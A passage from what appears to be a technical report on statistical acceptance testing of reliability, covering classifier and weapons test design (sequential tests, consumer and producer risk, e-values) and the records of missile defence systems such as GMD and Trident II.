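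In one example, the assessor begins 75% confident that a component's probability of failure per trial is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the trials are independent, every trial without failure adds confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls as failure-free trials accumulate. It falls because a very long run without failure becomes easier to explain by an unreliable component whose trials all share one outcome than by a reliable one with a small chance of failing each time. For example, the test generator might be producing only easy cases, or the scoring software might be missing the failures.

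Even slight doubt that the trials are independent can greatly weaken the claim they support. In one case, after 100,000 trials without failure, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000 if the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, but 1 in 10 if the assessor gives positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%.

That is a harsh worst case, because the 0.35% covers every degree of positive correlation and the method in effect places all of it on perfect correlation. Salako and Zhao also find situations in which assuming independence does little harm. For example, confidence keeps rising if the component may be free of faults, though they do not expect that of the machine-learned software in self-driving cars.

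A few failures can also increase confidence, because they show that the trials do not all share one outcome. If a great many successes follow, confidence can then approach certainty. The drone's testers could include images that the classifier got wrong during development and check that the scoring software records the errors. This would rule out one of the pessimistic explanations before the real test began.

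### Retesting after a fix

Suppose the classifier mislabels one tractor in 299 trials. The developers add tractors to the training data, retrain, rerun the same 299 images and get no failures. This result does not support a claim of 1 in 100, because they have fitted the classifier to the one image it got wrong, and a rerun without failures was likely whatever its failure probability. If the original failure probability had been 3 in 100, they would have had about nine images to correct, and the corrections might not have helped with other vehicles the classifier mislabels.

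Salako and Zhao describe the sounder practice for nuclear protection systems, in which engineers take the system offline and fix it before testing resumes with a new sequence of demands. For the drone, this means testing the retrained version on 299 new vehicles, because the earlier successes came from the old version.

An output that passes only after repair can legitimately count as a success when repair is part of the product. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues had four language models turn written descriptions into formal engineering models. A checking program examined each result, and the language model revised it until the checker found no errors. Only 309 of 604 first attempts passed, but all 604 eventually did, from which they calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.495% on the failure probability.

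That bound applies to the language models and the checker together, so it is fair for a user who will run both. However, the 604 cases may not be independent, because they come from giving the same 151 descriptions to four models. If the same descriptions are hard for all four, the number of independent trials is closer to 151 and the bound is closer to 2%. The drone has no in-flight checker with access to the true class of a vehicle, so only its first attempts count.

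### Tuning on the test set

Developers can also fit a classifier to the test without correcting a single image, by using test scores to choose between versions. Suppose they test 20 versions, each with a p of 1 in 100, on the same 299 vehicles. Each version has a 5% chance of making no errors. If the versions' errors are independent, the chance that at least one version makes none is 64%. Versions trained on similar data share many errors, which lowers this chance, but it stays above 5% unless they all fail on exactly the same images.

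*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes adjusting a model's settings on the test set as common practice. Automated development makes it easier to do this many times. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) compares methods that AI agents use to modify themselves and keep the changes that score well on a benchmark. Even with 10,000 test items, one method made 71 "false promotions", meaning it adopted changes that brought no real improvement.

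Researchers disagree about how much damage reusing a test set does in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews earlier studies that collected new test sets for heavily used benchmarks. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over, so reuse was probably not the main cause of the drop. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cautions that such evidence comes from leaderboards with a single score and may not apply to tests with several criteria.

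For an acceptance test, the fall in accuracy matters whatever its cause. A leaderboard is useful as long as it ranks the models correctly, but a buyer needs the value of p itself. The sealed test set that the Department of Defense manual requires prevents developers from tuning to it before the first test. Once the testers tell the developers which images failed, a second test needs new images.

### When the labels are wrong

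Suppose the testers use 3,000 images labelled "civilian", but 1% of them show military vehicles. A perfect classifier would label those 30 images military, and the test would count 30 errors. Its apparent failure probability would be 1%, ten times the drone's limit. When the label error rate exceeds the permitted p, as it does here, the test result mostly reflects the annotators' errors rather than the classifier's.

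In Patel and Jung's test on KITTI, the detector at one setting reported 1,536 cars where the annotators had marked no other type of object and no car that overlapped the detection more than slightly. Patel and Jung counted these as wrong detections, but did not measure how many were real cars that the annotators had missed. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues treat label errors as a general problem of such benchmarks in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026).

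Errors of this kind are easy to find because the classifier and the label disagree, and the testers can recheck 30 images in an afternoon. Mistakes that the classifier and the annotator share are more dangerous. For example, both may mistake a tractor under netting for a military vehicle. The annotator's label then keeps the tractor out of the civilian test set, and the classifier's error is counted as a correct military label. The hardest civilian vehicles are probably the most likely to be excluded this way, which makes p look lower than it is.

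To find images that the label and the classifier both get wrong, the testers have to recheck images on which the two agree, preferably against something better than the image, such as a record of which vehicles were on the range that day. If the test set contains as many military vehicles as civilian ones, one hidden failure per 1,000 "military" agreements would use up the drone's entire limit. To rule out that rate at 95% confidence, the testers have to recheck 2,995 randomly chosen "military" agreements and find no failures.

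## Consumer's risk, producer's risk and sequential tests

The zero-failure bound protects a buyer from accepting a bad component, but a test can also reject a good one. To control both errors, test planners choose two failure probabilities in advance: an *unacceptable level*, p1, that the test should reject, and a *good level*, p0, that it should pass. The *consumer's risk* is the chance that a component at the unacceptable level passes the test, and the *producer's risk* is the chance that a component at the good level fails the test.

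Suppose a vehicle classifier has a less demanding contract than the drone's. The buyer considers a failure probability p of 0.01 unacceptable, and the developer expects to deliver 0.001. In a test of 299 trials with no failures allowed, a classifier with p = 0.01 passes 5% of the time, which is the consumer's risk. A classifier with p = 0.001 passes with probability 0.999^299, or 74%, so it fails the test 26% of the time, which is the producer's risk. If the buyer instead allows one failure in 473 trials, the consumer's risk stays at 5% and the producer's risk falls to about 8%.

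### The operating characteristic curve

An *operating characteristic curve* plots the probability of passing a given test against the true failure probability. Each of the last three columns below gives five points on the curve of one test:

| True p | 299 trials, no failure allowed | 473 trials, one allowed | 628 trials, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.001 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
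| 0.002 | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.005 | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The three tests protect the buyer equally well at a failure rate of 0.01, but the longer ones are much less likely to reject a good classifier. The curve also shows the chance of passing at failure rates between the two levels, which neither risk describes. A classifier with a failure rate of 0.005 fails five times as often as the developer promised, but still passes the longest test 39% of the time.

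The *discrimination ratio* measures how far apart the two levels are. Here it is p1/p0, or 10. For equipment that runs continuously, it is the good mean time between failures divided by the unacceptable one. Roltsch (2024), in *The Robust Classical MTBF Test*, calculated that to hold both risks to about 20%, a test must last three times the unacceptable mean time between failures at a ratio of 3.5, eight times at a ratio of 2, and 19 times at a ratio of 1.5.

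If the good and unacceptable levels are equal, a ratio of 1, the two risks add up to 100% however many trials are run, because a component at that level either passes or fails. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, found that defence programs often have this flaw because they test against a single number. In one of Truett's examples, the limit is a 10% failure probability and the test allows two failures in 50 trials. A component that fails 5% of the time passes that test 54% of the time.

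### The howitzer example

The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) applies the same curve to equipment that runs for hours. Its *Reliability Test Planning* uses the example of a howitzer that must have a 75% chance of completing an 18-hour mission without failure. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−t/θ), where θ is the mean time between failures. With t at 18 and θ at 62.5, the chance is e^(−0.288), or 75%, so the mission requirement is equivalent to a mean of 62.5 hours between failures.

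DOT&E recommends testing against the requirement stated in hours where that makes sense, because it uses more of the data. A howitzer that breaks down three times in one mission has failed one mission, the same as a howitzer that breaks down once, but the record of hours and failures shows the difference.

The conversion can also mislead. A mean of 200 hours is equivalent to a 1% chance of failure on a two-hour flight, and testers can add up the flying hours of many bombs. DOT&E nonetheless calls that mean unreasonable for a bomb that never flies for more than 50 hours.

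DOT&E asks programs to include operating characteristic curves in their test plans, but it sets no default for either risk and expects each program to justify its own. Keeping the consumer's risk low in a short test can make the producer's risk very high. The howitzer has to run for 144 hours without a failure to hold the consumer's risk to 10%. A howitzer with a mean of 125 hours, twice the requirement, would fail that test 68% of the time. In an example from the guidance measured in miles, a test that allows one failure takes 7,780 miles and has a producer's risk of 58%. A test that allows five takes 18,550 miles and still has a producer's risk of 32%.

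### Wald's sequential test

A fixed-size test continues even when the results have already made the answer fairly clear. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in which the tester decides after every trial whether to accept, reject or continue. The Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC) explains the version for pass/fail trials, which applies to the classifier as follows.

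Suppose the trials so far contain k failures and s successes. The tester calculates how much more probable that record is for an unacceptable classifier than for a good one:

R = (p1/p0)^k × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^s

Each failure multiplies R by 10, and each success multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The tester accepts the classifier when R falls to a lower limit B, rejects it when R rises to an upper limit A, and otherwise runs another trial.

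The limits follow from the two risks. Every record that ends in acceptance is at most B times as probable at p1 as at p0. Adding up all such records, the chance of accepting an unacceptable classifier is at most B times the chance of accepting a good one. The same argument for rejection gives A. Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, so for a consumer's risk of 5% and a producer's risk of 10%:

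B = consumer's risk / (1 − producer's risk) = 0.05/0.90 = 0.056

A = (1 − consumer's risk) / producer's risk = 0.95/0.10 = 9.5

The tester accepts once the logarithm of R has fallen by 2.89. Each success lowers it by 0.00905, so the tester accepts if the first 320 trials all succeed. A failure raises the logarithm by 2.30, which takes about 254 more successes to offset. The tester rejects immediately if a failure occurs in the first six trials or a second failure occurs within the first 262.

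We can calculate the average length of the test from the same quantities. For a good classifier, the logarithm of R ends at −2.89 in 90% of tests and at 2.25 in the rest, so its average final value is −2.38. The logarithm falls by an average of 0.00674 per trial, so the test should take about 350 trials on average.

These figures are approximate because R usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. The effect is large here because one failure multiplies R by ten. An exact calculation gives a producer's risk of about 4% and a consumer's risk of 5.3%. The test takes an average of about 390 trials for a good classifier and about 210 for an unacceptable one.

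### Truncation and the standard plans

A classifier whose failure rate lies between the two levels can keep R between the limits for a long time. At a p of 0.003, Wald's test takes about 460 trials on average, and it has no maximum. Planners therefore truncate the test by setting a number of failures or trials at which it must end. In Schmuhl's Army example in *Sequential Testing*, testing a good component takes about 3,600 hours on average, but the program has to budget for 5,840.

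The Department of Defense's *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production*, better known as MIL-HDBK-781A, gives a rule for choosing the truncation point. For the classifier, this rule means rejection at the second failure or acceptance after 532 trials. The table compares the result with the earlier tests, assuming that Wald's other limits stay the same and that the fixed-size tests stop as soon as they have one failure too many:

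| Test | Consumer's risk | Producer's risk | Average trials at p = 0.001 | Most trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 trials, no failure allowed | 5.0% | 26% | 259 | 299 |
| 473 trials, one allowed | 5.0% | 8% | 459 | 473 |
| Wald's test | 5.3% | 4% | 390 | no limit |
| Wald's test, truncated | 5.5% | 9% | 360 | 532 |

The truncated test has nearly the same risks as the 473-trial test and needs about a fifth fewer trials on average, but the buyer has to be ready to pay for 59 more in the worst case.

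MIL-HDBK-781A also contains eight standard sequential plans with discrimination ratios of 1.5, 2 or 3. Six have risks of roughly 10% or 20%, and two short ones have risks of about 30%. Its worked example is a monthly batch of aircraft electronics, with a good level of 100 hours between failures, an unacceptable level of 50 and both risks at 20%. The batch is accepted at 487 hours of total test time, after failures at 50, 90, 120, 250 and 390 hours. If the fourth failure had come at 150 hours, the plan would have required immediate rejection. Acceptance supports only a modest claim, since the 80% lower confidence limit is 52 hours, barely above the unacceptable level.

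All eight plans assume a constant failure rate, so equipment is as likely to fail in its thousandth hour as in its first. Roltsch (2024) defends this assumption for testing new equipment, though it quotes a Pentagon guide that calls the assumption a fundamental limitation. In an example with a discrimination ratio of 2, only a narrow range of wear rates would let a system whose lifetime average is too low pass more than 20% of the time. Running the equipment for a while before the test narrows the range further.

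That defence concerns wear, which a frozen classifier does not have. Its failure rate changes with the traffic and scenery, so running it longer beforehand would not help.

### The ITEA comparison of five methods

In December 2025 the journal of the International Test and Evaluation Association (ITEA) published a comparison by Roltsch of five ways to test the reliability of IT systems. It claims that the newer methods shorten tests by 40% to 60% compared with the classical fixed-length test. In its example, the good level is 1,500 hours between critical failures and the unacceptable level is 500. These are the test lengths in hours:

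| Method | Consumer's risk 20% | Consumer's risk 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Classical fixed-length test | 1,497 | 602 |
| Fixed-length test with an earlier estimate | 1,151 | 255 |
| Sequential test with an earlier estimate | 526 to 1,926 | 217 to 1,299 |
| Two tests combined, counted in hours | 805 | 602 |
| Two tests combined, counted in pass/fail trials | 840 | 624 |

The savings vary more than claimed. At a 20% consumer's risk, the two combined methods save about 45%, but the fixed-length test with an earlier estimate saves only 23%. At 30%, that test saves 58%, one combined method saves nothing and the other takes slightly longer than the classical test. The sequential test can save almost two-thirds or take more than twice as long, and the comparison does not include its average.

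Much of the saving also comes from information outside the final test. Two of the methods use a Bayesian prior based on automated testing during development. Roltsch acknowledges that this prior is not objective. If it is too optimistic, the shorter test gives the buyer less protection than the stated risk implies.

### Checking the results while a test is running

Wald's limits account for a check after every trial, unlike those of a fixed-size test. MIL-HDBK-781A warns that accepting early in one of its fixed-duration tests invalidates the stated risks. Each extra check is another chance to pass, which is why two extensions of the 299-trial test raised the consumer's risk from 5% to about 9% in the previous section. A tester who keeps checking an ordinary significance test without limit is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, as *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid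 guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out.

*Anytime-valid* methods keep their guarantee however often the tester checks the data and whenever the test stops. Many of them use *e-values*, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone betting against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

For the classifier, the hypothesis is that p is 0.01 or worse. The tester starts with one dollar, gains 0.91% on each success and loses 90% on each failure. If p is exactly 0.01, each bet multiplies the tester's money by an average of 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the tester breaks even on average. If p is higher, the tester loses on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars to at most 1 in 20. A tester who accepts the classifier only at 20 dollars therefore has a consumer's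 risk of at most 5%.

The winnings are 1/R, the inverse of Wald's ratio. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a test of this kind is Wald's test with one of its two limits removed. Here only the acceptance limit remains. The tester can give up at any time, or find more money and carry on, without raising the consumer's risk. Acceptance takes 332 straight successes, compared with 299 in the fixed-size test, because this test can continue after a failure. Each failure again adds about 254 to the number of successes needed.

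The same method can produce a *confidence sequence*. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define this as a series of confidence sets, one after each trial, such that with a stated probability every set contains the true value. The tester bets against every candidate value of p at once and discards a value when the winnings against it reach 20 dollars.

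Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one whose width depends only on the number of trials to decide whether a model breaks a rule too often. With a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, this sequence would require about 32,300 trials without a failure, almost 100 times as many as the bet above. It is better suited to limits of 10% or more.

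Some Bayesians deny that repeated checks need a correction. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that a posterior distribution depends only on the prior and the data, so the reason for stopping does not matter. That is correct for a statement of belief, but the posterior does not limit how often a bad component passes. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes simulations in which testers kept checking a fair coin for bias. The share of wrong verdicts approached 100% with ordinary significance tests and levelled off at just over 20% with Bayes factors, a Bayesian measure of evidence. An official who has promised a 5% consumer's risk would need limits designed for repeated checks.

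### Sequential tests in AI evaluation

Researchers have recently applied sequential tests to AI systems, mostly to save effort. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses one to compare two robot control programs on pass/fail tasks, running more trials when the programs are closely matched. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that such tests needed 25% to 35% fewer evaluations, or about 500 to 700 fewer simulations. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey, cautions that comparing two language models of similar ability may require almost the full benchmark. An acceptance test has the same limitation when a component's true p is close to the requirement.

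Zhou and colleagues use e-values to search for weak spots. Their auditor chooses each test case in light of earlier results and bets that accuracy is below a required level for some group making up at least 5% of inputs. They tried this on software that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The software agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate experiment with simulated faults, an auditor who already knew the weak spot could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

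Letting testers choose where to look could save a lot of time with a bad classifier. If they suspect it fails on snow-covered vans, they can test those first and perhaps reject it within a day. But such a sample can't be used to estimate p, and how informative a pass is depends on the auditor's skill. In the paper's experiments, weaker strategies often passed systems that had a serious fault.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This probability falls as testing reveals more kinds of failure, and the paper's method lets the developer determine when it is below a chosen limit. On records of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard estimator corrected for repeated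 checks.

Li and colleagues leave known failures out of the bound because developers can often fix them or plan for them. An army could use the method to decide when to stop looking for unknown failures. The army would still need a separate bound on p, because a classifier with no unknown failures could still mislabel tractors every day.

### Who should bear which risk

The names of the two risks come from commerce, where a buyer who accepts a bad batch usually suffers the consequences. If an army accepts a bad target classifier, much of the harm may fall on people in civilian vehicles, who have no say in how high the "consumer's risk" is set.

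Truett advises setting the consumer's risk according to the consequences of wrongly passing a system, ideally at 10% or less, but notes that 20% is also common. When resources are short, planners have to choose which risk to increase. In an example with 50 trials, where a 10% failure rate is good and a 20% rate is unacceptable, allowing six failures gives a consumer's risk of 10% and a producer's risk of 23%. Allowing seven raises the consumer's risk to 19% and lowers the producer's risk to 12%.

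There is a strong case for keeping the consumer's risk low when the failure is a wrongful strike. If the buyer of the classifier extends the zero-failure test from 299 trials to 459, the consumer's risk falls from 5% to 1% and the producer's risk rises from 26% to 37%. If good and unacceptable classifiers are equally common, the longer test does less expected harm whenever wrongly accepting a classifier is more than about three times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. If nine in ten candidates are good, the threshold is about 25 times. Accepting a classifier that contributes to many wrongful strikes could plausibly be worse than a wrongful rejection by more than either factor.

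But rejecting a good classifier can also lead to civilian deaths. If tired crews mistake 2 in 100 civilian vehicles for military ones, rejecting a classifier with a p of 0.001 leaves more people in danger. The army should compare the unacceptable level with the error rate of the method it uses now. It should also consider whether the classifier would lead to more strikes, since a lower error rate per vehicle could still mean more errors in total.

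A high producer's risk gives developers a reason to exceed the requirement. But to have a 90% chance of passing the drone's 2,995-vehicle test without a failure, a developer would have to deliver a classifier with a failure probability p of about 1 in 28,000. Many could not, and some might tune their classifier to the test or decide not to bid.

More trials can reduce both risks. For the example classifier, allowing two failures in 838 trials gives a consumer's risk of 1% and a producer's risk of about 5%. For the drone, with an unacceptable level of 1 in 1,000 and a good level of 1 in 10,000, achieving the same risks requires about 8,400 vehicles. Realistically, only stored images could supply that many.

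## What small numbers of live firings show about missiles and munitions

A team can run a classifier on thousands of stored images because each image costs little and can be reused. Testing a missile from launch to impact requires firing it, which destroys the missile and often the target. Engineers call this *destructive testing*, and it keeps samples small.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is an extreme case of limited live testing. The United States built it to stop a few long-range missiles aimed at its territory. Each interceptor releases a kill vehicle, which steers itself into the incoming warhead in space. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost at about $70 million per interceptor and $200 million to $300 million per test, and counts only 20 intercept tests in 25 years. More frequent testing would require more trained staff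 and test ranges, and few spare interceptors are available.

For weapons, testers usually state the result as a *reliability*, the chance that a shot succeeds, or 1 − p. Put this way, the zero-failure bound becomes a lower bound of α^(1/n) after n successes in a row, with α at 0.05 for 95% confidence:

| Straight successes | Reliability shown at 90% confidence | At 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 55% |
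| 10 | 79% | 74% |
| 20 | 89% | 86% |
| 22 | 90% | 87% |
| 29 | 92% | 90% |

At its past rate and cost of testing, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) program would need about 36 years and $7 billion to run the 29 tests that could show 90% reliability at 95% confidence.

Its planned successor has the same problem. The Pentagon intends to buy 31 Next Generation Interceptors at more than half a billion dollars each, and to use ten of them for testing. If all ten tests succeeded, they would show a reliability above 74%. Motor problems have delayed the programme by 18 months, according to Novelly (2026), in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

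### Sampling from a finite lot

The table treats missiles as draws from an endless production line. A buyer of ammunition often wants to know only how many duds are in one delivery. In *lot acceptance sampling*, the buyer fires some rounds from the lot and, if few enough fail, accepts the rest.

Every good round fired leaves a higher share of duds among the rounds that remain, so the next shot is slightly more likely to find one. The hypergeometric distribution accounts for this. If a lot of N rounds contains D duds, the chance that n rounds chosen at random include no dud is

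C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

If 5 rounds in a lot of 50 are duds, firing 18 gives a 90% chance of finding at least one. An unlimited lot with the same share of duds would require 22 firings. The small lot needs fewer firings because the test uses up much of it. With 100 duds in a lot of 1,000, the buyer still has to fire 22 rounds.

If all 18 rounds work, the buyer can claim with 90% confidence that the lot contained fewer than five duds. But any duds are among the 32 unfired rounds, and four duds in 32 is 12.5%, so the test doesn't show that fewer than 10% of those are duds. Ruling out even a single dud is impractical, because the buyer would have to fire 45 of the 50 rounds to have a 90% chance of finding it.

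The formula also assumes that the buyer chooses the rounds at random. If the manufacturer picks them, or they all come from the first crate produced, the result may be weak evidence about the other rounds.

### Three American records

The table below gives exact 95% lower and upper bounds for GMD and two other systems. Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) protects smaller areas against shorter-range missiles, and the Trident II is a nuclear missile launched from submarines.

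| Record | Successes | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GMD, 1999 to 2023 | 12 of 20 | 39% to 78% |
| GMD, with a disputed hit scored as a failure | 11 of 20 | 35% to 74% |
| GMD, tests since 2014 | 4 of 4 | above 47% |
| GMD, tests in which the kill vehicle separated | 12 of 15 | 56% to 94% |
| THAAD, 2006 to 2019 | 16 of 16 | above 83% |
| Trident II development, 1987 to 1990 | 22 of 28 | 62% to 90% |
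| Trident II, December 1989 to August 2008 | 124 of 124 | above 97.6% |

The official tally of GMD intercepts seems to count one test as two successes. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 11 hits and eight failures, but its headline is "12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts". The extra success probably comes from the March 2019 test, in which two interceptors flew at one target. A Department of Defense fact sheet (2018) had given 10 successes in 18 attempts, so that test seems to have added two successes and one attempt. Another test succeeded in December 2023, which American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) calls the 13th intercept. Counted by test, the total is 12 successes in 20.

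The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in 20 tests. The difference apparently comes from a test in September 2006, when the interceptor struck the target a glancing blow. The Missile Defense Agency scores it as a success, but Michael Gilmore, when he was director of DOT&E, called it "a hit, but not a kill", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. How this test is scored changes both ends of the range by only four or five percentage points, far less than the width of the range.

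### How alike the GMD shots were

A more serious problem is that the 20 GMD tests involved several designs. According to Lewis and Grego's *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (2021), the first ten used prototype kill vehicles, and five of those tests succeeded. The later tests used several production versions. If an analyst excluded the tests before 2014 because they involved older designs, the remaining four successes in four tests would show only that reliability is above 47%. Even those four tests involved more than one design, since the kill vehicle changed between them and the 2023 test used a new booster configuration.

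The failures also occurred in different parts of the system. In two tests the interceptor never left the ground, and in three the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. Only 15 tests therefore measured the kill vehicle's ability to find the target, and it missed in three of them. A program may have fewer tests of its seeker (the sensor and software that find the target and guide the weapon to it) than missiles fired.

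The tests took place under favourable conditions. In early testing, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target before the kill vehicle took over, according to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The American Physical Society notes that in every successful test, planners chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. In December 2008, the decoys failed to deploy, but the test still counted as a success. Lewis and Grego list one night launch, in December 2002, but its kill vehicle did not separate, so the test provided no evidence about finding a target at night.

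Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported that the agency's director defended the May 2017 test, the first against a target of intercontinental range, as realistic and said it replicated a threat that worried the agency. DOT&E's evaluation for fiscal year 2025, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, reports that GMD has demonstrated a capability against a few missiles with simple countermeasures. It also finds that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than for realism. These judgments are compatible because one good test can show that an intercept is possible, but estimating how often intercepts would succeed in a war requires tests under realistic wartime conditions.

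The military compensates for modest reliability by firing several interceptors at each target. If each has a 60% chance of success and they fail independently, four have a 97% chance of at least one hit. But if the same decoy fools all four, the extra three do not improve the chance of a hit. The agency has tested a salvo only once, with two interceptors.

### THAAD and Trident II

THAAD's tests are more uniform, since all of them used the operationally configured interceptor. Two tests had two targets each. Counting each of those tests once, rather than once per target, gives 14 successes in 14 and reduces the lower bound from 83% to 81%. The Missile Defense Agency leaves out four tests in which the target malfunctioned and no interceptor flew. That seems fair, because the interceptor had no chance to fail, but a tester should write down such a rule before the test. DOT&E still wants flight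 tests and simulations of more complex engagements and larger raids.

Trident II has a far longer record, beginning with mixed results in development. GAO's *Navy Strategic Forces* (1990) reports 19 launches from land between January 1987 and January 1989, with 15 successes, one partial success, two failures and one aborted test. Nine launches from submarines followed, and the full report, GAO's *Trident II Missile Contract Incentives*, records that two of them failed. Engineers took corrective action after each failure. Because the missile changed during testing, the combined record of 22 full successes in 28 tests probably understates the reliability of the version that emerged from development.

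In August 2008 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2008), announced 124 consecutive successful launches since 1989. The run began just after the second submarine-launch failure. Starting a count right after a failure usually makes the record look better than it is, though here the correction is a reason to start there. Including that failure would lower the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability only from 97.6% to 96.3%.

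The record since then is harder to use. The US Navy had counted 197 successful launches by September 2025 (Crew-Kelly, 2025, *Successful Trident II D5 Life Extension (D5LE) Launches Demonstrate Continued Readiness*), but reliability can't be calculated without the number of attempts. An unofficial tally, Seaforces Online's *UGM-133 Trident II SLBM missile*, lists 191 successes in 196 sea launches. The latest failure was a launch from a British submarine in January 2024. If that tally is right, the bounds on reliability are 95% and 99%. The tally includes both the original missile and a life-extended version, so the shots are again not identical.

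The scripting of test launches is less of a problem for Trident II than for GMD. A ballistic missile flies to preset coordinates and does not have to recognise anything on arrival, so a test flight over the ocean can resemble a wartime flight quite closely. A GMD interceptor has to pick out a warhead from whatever objects the enemy has released around it.

### The case for small samples

Scoring a firing only as a hit or a miss discards much of the information it provides. In *General Catalog of Artificial Space Objects*, McDowell calls pass/fail scoring of rocket launches "rather a blunt instrument". Test missiles transmit measurements throughout the flight, and in tests a Trident II carries instruments in place of its warheads, according to CSIS. When a GMD interceptor missed in December 2010, the target, booster, kill vehicle release and external sensors had all worked, according to Air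 & Space Forces Magazine's *No Early Christmas Present*. So the engineers could concentrate on the kill vehicle, and the official record attributes the miss to a guidance error in the final seconds.

Measurements can also show that a success was narrow. In November 2020 a ship-based Aegis interceptor destroyed a target of intercontinental range, but the Missile Defense Agency's director said it had needed "the highest divert" (largest sideways correction) of any test. A pass/fail count would treat this shot the same as an easy one.

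Testers can support a stronger claim by measuring how close each firing came to failure than by recording only whether it passed. Suppose they measure the peak pressure in ten rocket motors, and a motor bursts if the pressure exceeds a known limit. If pressures follow a normal distribution and the limit is 3.98 sample standard deviations above the average, testers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99% of motors stay below it. If they recorded only that all ten motors passed, they could claim just 74% at the same confidence. The improvement depends entirely on the normal distribution being accurate for rare, very high pressures, which ten measurements cannot confirm.

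Tests of individual parts add evidence too. A factory can fire hundreds of igniters for less than the cost of one missile, and 299 firings without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the igniter's failure probability is below 1 in 100. Such tests can miss faults that appear only when the parts work together in flight.

Simulation can cover more combinations than live firings, if flight data support the model. DOT&E found that independent accreditation of the Missile Defense Agency's models had sped up but still had significant gaps. In fiscal year 2024 the agency stopped funding a complete digital simulation of the missile-defence system, and DOT&E considers it impossible to fully assess effectiveness without one. In 2024 GAO found that simulations used to test the Next Generation Interceptor did not fully represent how the military would use it. GAO reported in December 2025 that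 the Pentagon nonetheless plans to rely more on digital tools in testing. Combining simulated and flight results also requires judging how much weight to give each, and a Bayesian model can make that judgment explicit.

Testing also continues after delivery. GAO's 1994 report *Trident II* describes 28 initial evaluation flights, followed by six missiles a year and extra launches when a submarine entered service or finished a major overhaul. Engineers use the term *stockpile surveillance* for regular firings from the stock. Six successes in one year show only that reliability is above 61%, so the annual sample is useful mainly for detecting a large decline. Six shots would have a 74% chance of producing at least one failure if ageing cut reliability to 80%, but only a 26% chance if it cut reliability to 95%.

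Combat provides further firings, under conditions that testers don't control. The Missile Defense Agency analysed how its systems performed in real attacks, and DOT&E called the work highly valuable for improving software and finding features to add to tests. But DOT&E had no access to the Army's data on the performance of Patriot, an air-defence system used in Ukraine.

### What firings reveal about a learned seeker

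GMD's kill vehicle compares its sensor data with stored information about the warhead's expected appearance. A learned seeker would instead learn what a target looks like from training images. Suppose an army buys missiles with such a seeker, fires 20 of them at tanks on one sunny desert range, and hits every time.

The 20 firings are a reasonable sample of the rocket motors, because the factory made each motor separately and the firings include some of the variation between them. They support a reliability above 86% in those conditions. The seeker's software is the same in all 20 missiles, but the scene varies in use. For the seeker, 20 shots at similar tanks in similar light are closer to one trial than to 20, like frames of one vehicle. If the seeker fails whenever a tank is in shade, and half of the tanks in the war are in shade, its reliability is at most 50%, and more shots at tanks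 in the sun would not reveal this.

Firing 18 missiles from a lot of 50 helps estimate how common cracked motors are in the lot, because only some missiles would have them. Lot sampling doesn't help with a fault in the learned software, because all 50 missiles share it, and whether it causes a miss depends on where the army fires them.

If the army spread its 20 shots over 20 scenes drawn at random from the expected conditions of use, the 86% bound would apply to the seeker as well. This design is much better, but it can still find only common faults. A seeker that fails in one scene in 20 would complete all 20 shots without a miss 36% of the time.

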